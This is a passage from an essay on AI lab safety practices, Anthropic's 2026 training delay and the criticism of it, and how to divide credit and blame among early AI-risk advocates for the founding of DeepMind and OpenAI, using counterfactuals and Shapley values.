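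On 30 November, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced something close to a pause. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he calls six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily stopped the general release of new frontier models.

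Lifland was less impressed by the training delay. By his group's model, it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods in the meantime. He thinks that figure is slightly too low, but even three times as long would be much less than six weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in its own research would matter more. He estimates that it would delay the main milestones by two to four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

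### "Not a safe AI company"

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to appeal to investors, staff and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

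Many of them come from the network that had supplied Anthropic's founders and first funding. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. So did Geoffrey Irving, once a colleague of Amodei's on OpenAI's safety team, and Douglas Hofstadter, whose book had helped convince the young Hassabis that a computer could think. But Émile Torres also signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026) pointed out this range in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, while Verdon objects mainly to regulation, so their agreement is more about Anthropic's power and branding than its safeguards.

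The signers single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They do not rank it below its competitors. David Krueger signed the statement and also sat on the panel whose average put Anthropic first in the Index. These positions are consistent because the best grade was a C+.

### Beliefs, staff or outside pressure

The founders' fear of AI does not fully explain the higher grades, because such fear is neither sufficient for caution nor always necessary. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most founders, yet xAI fell from a D to an F in the latest Index. Google held its chatbots back longer than OpenAI did, even though it had no founder from the network. The founders' beliefs best explain the early choices at Anthropic and DeepMind, since DeepMind's founders asked for a safety board in 2014 when nobody was making them do so.

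Staff may explain more of what happened later. People who wanted to work on safety went to the labs known for it, where they wrote the frameworks and ran the tests. If so, OpenAI's grade should have fallen after it lost much of its safety staff in 2024. Instead, it rose from a D+ in the first Index, late that year, to a C+ in December 2025, before slipping to a C. This is a rough check, because the institute changed its methods between editions and the grades depend heavily on documents, which a smaller team can still write.

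Staff also have less power than one would expect from their numbers. OpenAI's employees forced their board to back down in 2023, but they did it to bring Altman back, and Turner could not stop Google's military agreement. The effects of founders' beliefs and of staff are also hard to separate, because researchers like Leike chose Anthropic partly for its founders' reputation. xAI helps to separate them because its founder professed the fear without hiring people who shared it, and the experts gave the company an F.

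Outside pressure has grown quickly. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and the Index's reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. They also thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation. Mistral came last despite the EU's rules, but those rules had little force when the institute stopped collecting evidence, because the European Commission could not enforce them on general-purpose models until August.

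Customers and investors have pushed the labs both toward and away from caution. Amodei says they sometimes reward responsible practices, as recruits do. But the Department of War wanted fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons than Anthropic would accept. Investors did not seem troubled by the November statement. The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the most any company has raised this way.

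Of the three explanations, the founders and the staff they attracted best explain which companies acted first, and law increasingly explains what the others do. Nine companies are too few to measure how much each explanation contributed. Any company with the most powerful models might test them more and publish more about them, because it has more to test and more people watching. The sample does not include a company that leads the field but has no tie to the network, which would be the most useful case for checking this possibility.

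### Did the careful labs pull the others along?

The frameworks are the best evidence that the founders' concern made their labs more careful. Anthropic wrote the first one, its rivals wrote similar documents, and according to GovAI such frameworks became a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Some of the outside pressure on Meta and xAI therefore began inside labs that the network had helped to staff. The practice of having outside evaluators work inside a company may be spreading in the same way. Amodei committed Anthropic to it this autumn, and says that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

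Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one improved, four fell and three stayed where they were, so the grades do not show rivals catching up. The labs have also copied one another in loosening their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause even if rivals did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

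Careful labs seem to have influenced rivals most on practices that slow development only slightly, such as testing models and publishing the results. They have not persuaded anyone to make a binding promise to stop. They have also given rivals reasons to hurry, as when a false rumour about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

Anthropic's delay will be an unusually clear test of whether a careful lab can change what other labs do. A lab with a three-month lead that delays training for six weeks could lose nearly half that lead unless its competitors slow down too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. If OpenAI delays a training run of its own, Amodei will have his best example yet of such influence. If it uses the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have less reason to wait next time.

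## How to divide credit and blame among several causes

Two people can agree about everything that happened in DeepMind's first years and still disagree about how much of it the advocates caused. Both may accept that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, that Thiel's firm funded the laboratory, and that the founders had some chance of finding the money elsewhere. Yet one may say that DeepMind exists because of the introduction, and the other that the introduction was a minor cause. They may have different alternative histories in mind, or use different rules for dividing credit. Or their real disagreement may be about whether the advocates behaved badly, which is a separate question.

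### What makes a what-if credible

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed what-ifs as "parlour games" and thought people used them to support opinions they already held. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for telling good what-ifs from bad ones. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) revised and extended their list.

One criterion for a good counterfactual is that it changes as little of real history as possible. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could easily have failed, so one can imagine him surviving without altering much else. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so many other things that nobody could trace democracy's effect on the Cold War.

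By this standard, it is reasonable to ask what would have happened if Hassabis had not got to talk to Thiel in August 2010. A world without the transhumanist movement is much harder to describe, because Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky would all have led different lives.

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, objects that this rule is not universal. If an event would not have happened without some cause, then that cause helps to explain it, however far-fetched a world without the cause may be. Far-fetched worlds are harder to judge because we have no similar cases to compare them with. In the debate about the labs, we can judge fairly reliably what would have happened without one conversation, but critics and defenders of the advocates mostly care about what would have happened if nobody had given any warnings, which is much harder to judge.

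Whether a cause made a difference can also depend on how we imagine it being absent. Virmajoki, for example, had oatmeal for breakfast. If the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. Similarly, if Thiel had missed the Summit, DeepMind's founders could have tried another investor, but if he had heard their pitch and turned it down, other investors might have wondered why.

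The assumptions in a counterfactual must also be consistent with one another, which philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because engineers would have developed cars instead. Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology for cars could have built railways too. Assuming that Google would have made the same offer for DeepMind without Thiel's money would be a similar mistake, because that money had paid for part of what Google wanted.

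Levy also warns that history may return to its old course. Many people have called the 1965 Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku an important cause of the United States' escalation of the war in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." An AGI company that missed one chance to raise money would perhaps have waited three years for the next in 2010 and a few months in 2021.

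An estimate of when DeepMind would have started without Thiel deserves more trust than any estimate of how much later AGI would arrive, because a longer chain of events has more chances for something to redirect it.

People who apply these standards can still disagree. Levy notes that scholars who stress chance and scholars who stress large social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest testing such conclusions by predicting what documents will show before anyone reads them. Their example is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt effectively settled the issue in 1940, but archives later showed that the two countries kept quarrelling about it for decades.

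People who disagree about DeepMind could predict what David Gammon's letters from 2010 contain before reading them. Gammon, a British investor, came close to backing DeepMind before Thiel did. Anyone who thinks he would have funded a laboratory should predict that the letters mention a sum and terms, while anyone who doubts it should predict friendly interest and no figures. If both sides write down their predictions and how confident they are, neither can later claim to have expected whatever the letters turn out to contain.

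### The but-for effect and the Shapley value

People who agree on what would have happened otherwise still need a rule for dividing credit and blame. The simplest is to use each party's counterfactual (or "but-for") effect, which is how much better or more likely that party made the outcome. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, defending this way of thinking: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done."

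Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the but-for effect gives the wrong answer when several parties are involved. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so each man's but-for effect is zero, even though between them they produced it. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Whichever of Newton and Leibniz joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

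In an invented example closer to DeepMind's case, founders who have both an introducer and an investor are certain to start an AGI company. Founders who lack either or both start one with probability 0.6, because they may find another way. Without founders, the probability is zero.

| Order of joining | Founders add | Introducer adds | Investor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, introducer, investor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
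| Founders, investor, introducer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Introducer, founders, investor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Investor, founders, introducer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Introducer, investor, founders | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Investor, introducer, founders | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.73** | **0.13** | **0.13** |
| **But-for effect** | **1** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

The but-for effects add up to 1.8, although there is only one company to explain, while the Shapley values add up to 1 before rounding. So one person can credit the introducer with 0.4 and another with 0.13, and both can have calculated correctly. The but-for effect of 0.4 is how much the introducer raised the chance of success, and the Shapley value of 0.13 is the introducer's share of the credit when all the shares must add up to 1.

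Both measures depend on which people are counted as a single party. Suppose the introducer and the investor belong to the same network. Without the network, the founders lose both but still succeed with probability 0.6, so the network's but-for effect is 0.4, not the 0.8 obtained by adding the two separate effects. Adding up the separate effects of a network's introductions, investments and grants is likely to count the same effect several times.

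The Shapley value has a similar problem in reverse. If there are three founders and the company needs all of them, the introducer's share falls from 0.13 to 0.08, though nothing about the introduction has changed. Sempere found the same effect in an invented example about vaccination in India. A charity that sent reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when he treated the government as one party, but only about 45,000 when he split it into ten agencies.

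Sempere's best argument for the Shapley value is about people who are still deciding what to do. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both want the largest but-for effect, they choose the joint project because each can claim all 15 units, and the total good is 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each would get credit for only 7.5 units of the joint project, so they choose the separate projects.

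But suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can now add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going her own way. If she still credits herself with only half of the 15, she will go her own way and add 5 fewer units. A defender of the Shapley value can rightly answer that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed, but then only her choice remains, and the Shapley value is the same as the but-for effect.

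*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines how to share blame when a group does worse than it could have. The but-for measure can assign more blame than there is loss to explain. The Shapley value avoids this, but it sometimes gives an agent more blame for acting in a way that improves the group's result. The paper also shows that only the Shapley value adds up to the total, treats equal agents equally, and never lowers an agent's share when its contributions grow. Any method with all three properties will therefore sometimes give an agent more blame for improving the result.

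The Shapley value also faces a practical objection. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that it could in principle handle charities whose benefits come in large jumps, but say it needs far more information than anyone has. Using it requires knowing what every possible group would have achieved, which means 8 groups for three parties (counting the empty one) and 1,024 for ten. We can observe the result only for the group that actually formed.

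The but-for effect is the better measure of whether early AI-risk advocacy changed anything, as long as one imagines removing all of the advocacy at once. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility among people who acted together, such as the founders and investors of one lab.

### Two routes to OpenAI

The advocates could have affected OpenAI in two ways. They may have helped to create DeepMind, which then alarmed OpenAI's founders, or they may have persuaded those founders directly, through Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advocacy was necessary for DeepMind with probability 0.5, and that DeepMind was necessary for OpenAI with probability 0.6. The route through DeepMind was then necessary with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Suppose also that direct persuasion was necessary with probability 0.4. If the routes are independent,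 the chance that at least one of them was necessary is

1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.4) = 0.58.

The next table changes one input at a time by 0.2 in each direction.

| Input | Combined figure if 0.2 lower | Combined figure if 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy necessary for DeepMind (0.5) | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| DeepMind necessary for OpenAI (0.6) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Direct persuasion necessary for OpenAI (0.4) | 0.44 | 0.72 |

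Direct persuasion matters about twice as much as either of the other inputs because it leads to OpenAI in one step. The other route takes two steps, and a change in the first has less effect because the second is doubtful. Given these figures, someone asking whether advocacy created OpenAI would learn more from what Altman and Musk were reading in 2014 than from who introduced whom to Thiel in 2010.

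The routes are probably not independent. If OpenAI was fragile, losing any one of its causes might have stopped it, so both routes would tend to be necessary in the same possible histories. Both routes also involved Musk, who heard about the danger of AI from a founder of DeepMind. The combined figure falls to 0.40 if the histories in which each route was necessary overlap as much as possible, and rises to 0.70 if they don't overlap at all.

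The formula also leaves out cases in which OpenAI would still have been founded if either DeepMind or direct persuasion had been missing, but not if both had been. Removing the advocacy could remove both. On the original figures, these cases make up at most 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 of histories, so including them would raise the total from 0.58 to at most 0.70. Much of that 0.12 probably belongs in the total, because without the advocacy Altman would have had neither DeepMind to worry about nor Bostrom's reasons for worrying.

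All these figures concern OpenAI as its founders launched it in 2015. Even with a figure of 1, we would not know how long Google would have taken to build large language models if OpenAI had not existed.

### Causing the labs and being to blame for them

Altman and Habryka both think Yudkowsky helped bring the labs about, but they disagree about whether the result was good. Even if the labs were a disaster, that would not mean everyone who helped cause them deserves blame.

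In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame and define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before the result depends on any other single vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. If either DeepMind or Bostrom's book would have been enough to produce OpenAI, each has a responsibility of 1/2, although OpenAI would still have been founded if only one of them had been missing.

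Blame depends on what a person knew, or should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman alone caused the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

This makes dates important. In 2010 Yudkowsky knew that Legg hoped to build AGI, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that a start-up with no money would lead to a race among rich companies. By 2013, if Landau-Taylor remembers correctly, the head of MIRI accepted that publicity about AGI might well inspire people to build it. The same kind of advocacy therefore deserves more blame for its part in the founding of OpenAI than in that of DeepMind, even if it affected both equally.

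What it would have cost to act differently matters as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, included this in their definition. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a slightly simpler version:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) / N.

Here δ is how much the person thought the act raised the probability of the bad outcome, c is the extra cost of the alternative, and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much costs count. Suppose an author and an investor each think they are raising the chance of a dangerous race by 0.1, and N is 10. The author could avoid this only by warning nobody, at a cost of 8, and so has a blameworthiness of 0.02. The investor could avoid it by putting the money elsewhere, at a cost of 1, and so has a blameworthiness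 of 0.09. The investor is 4.5 times as blameworthy, although both expected to do the same harm.

This formula gives a strange result when many people do the same thing. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each man expects at least ten of the others to overfish, so he thinks his own choice makes no difference. They all overfish and the fish die, yet each man's blameworthiness is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame first. The group is very blameworthy if the men could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly blameworthy if they had no way to talk to one another. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among the men.

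Lab founders who say that powerful AI is coming regardless are in the same position as the fishermen. Each may be right that stopping alone would change little, but that does not excuse them as a group if they could have agreed to slow down. Page Hedley proposed a coalition to do that at OpenAI in 2017. Nobody knows how much the labs would have had to give up for it, because they never seriously tried to form one.
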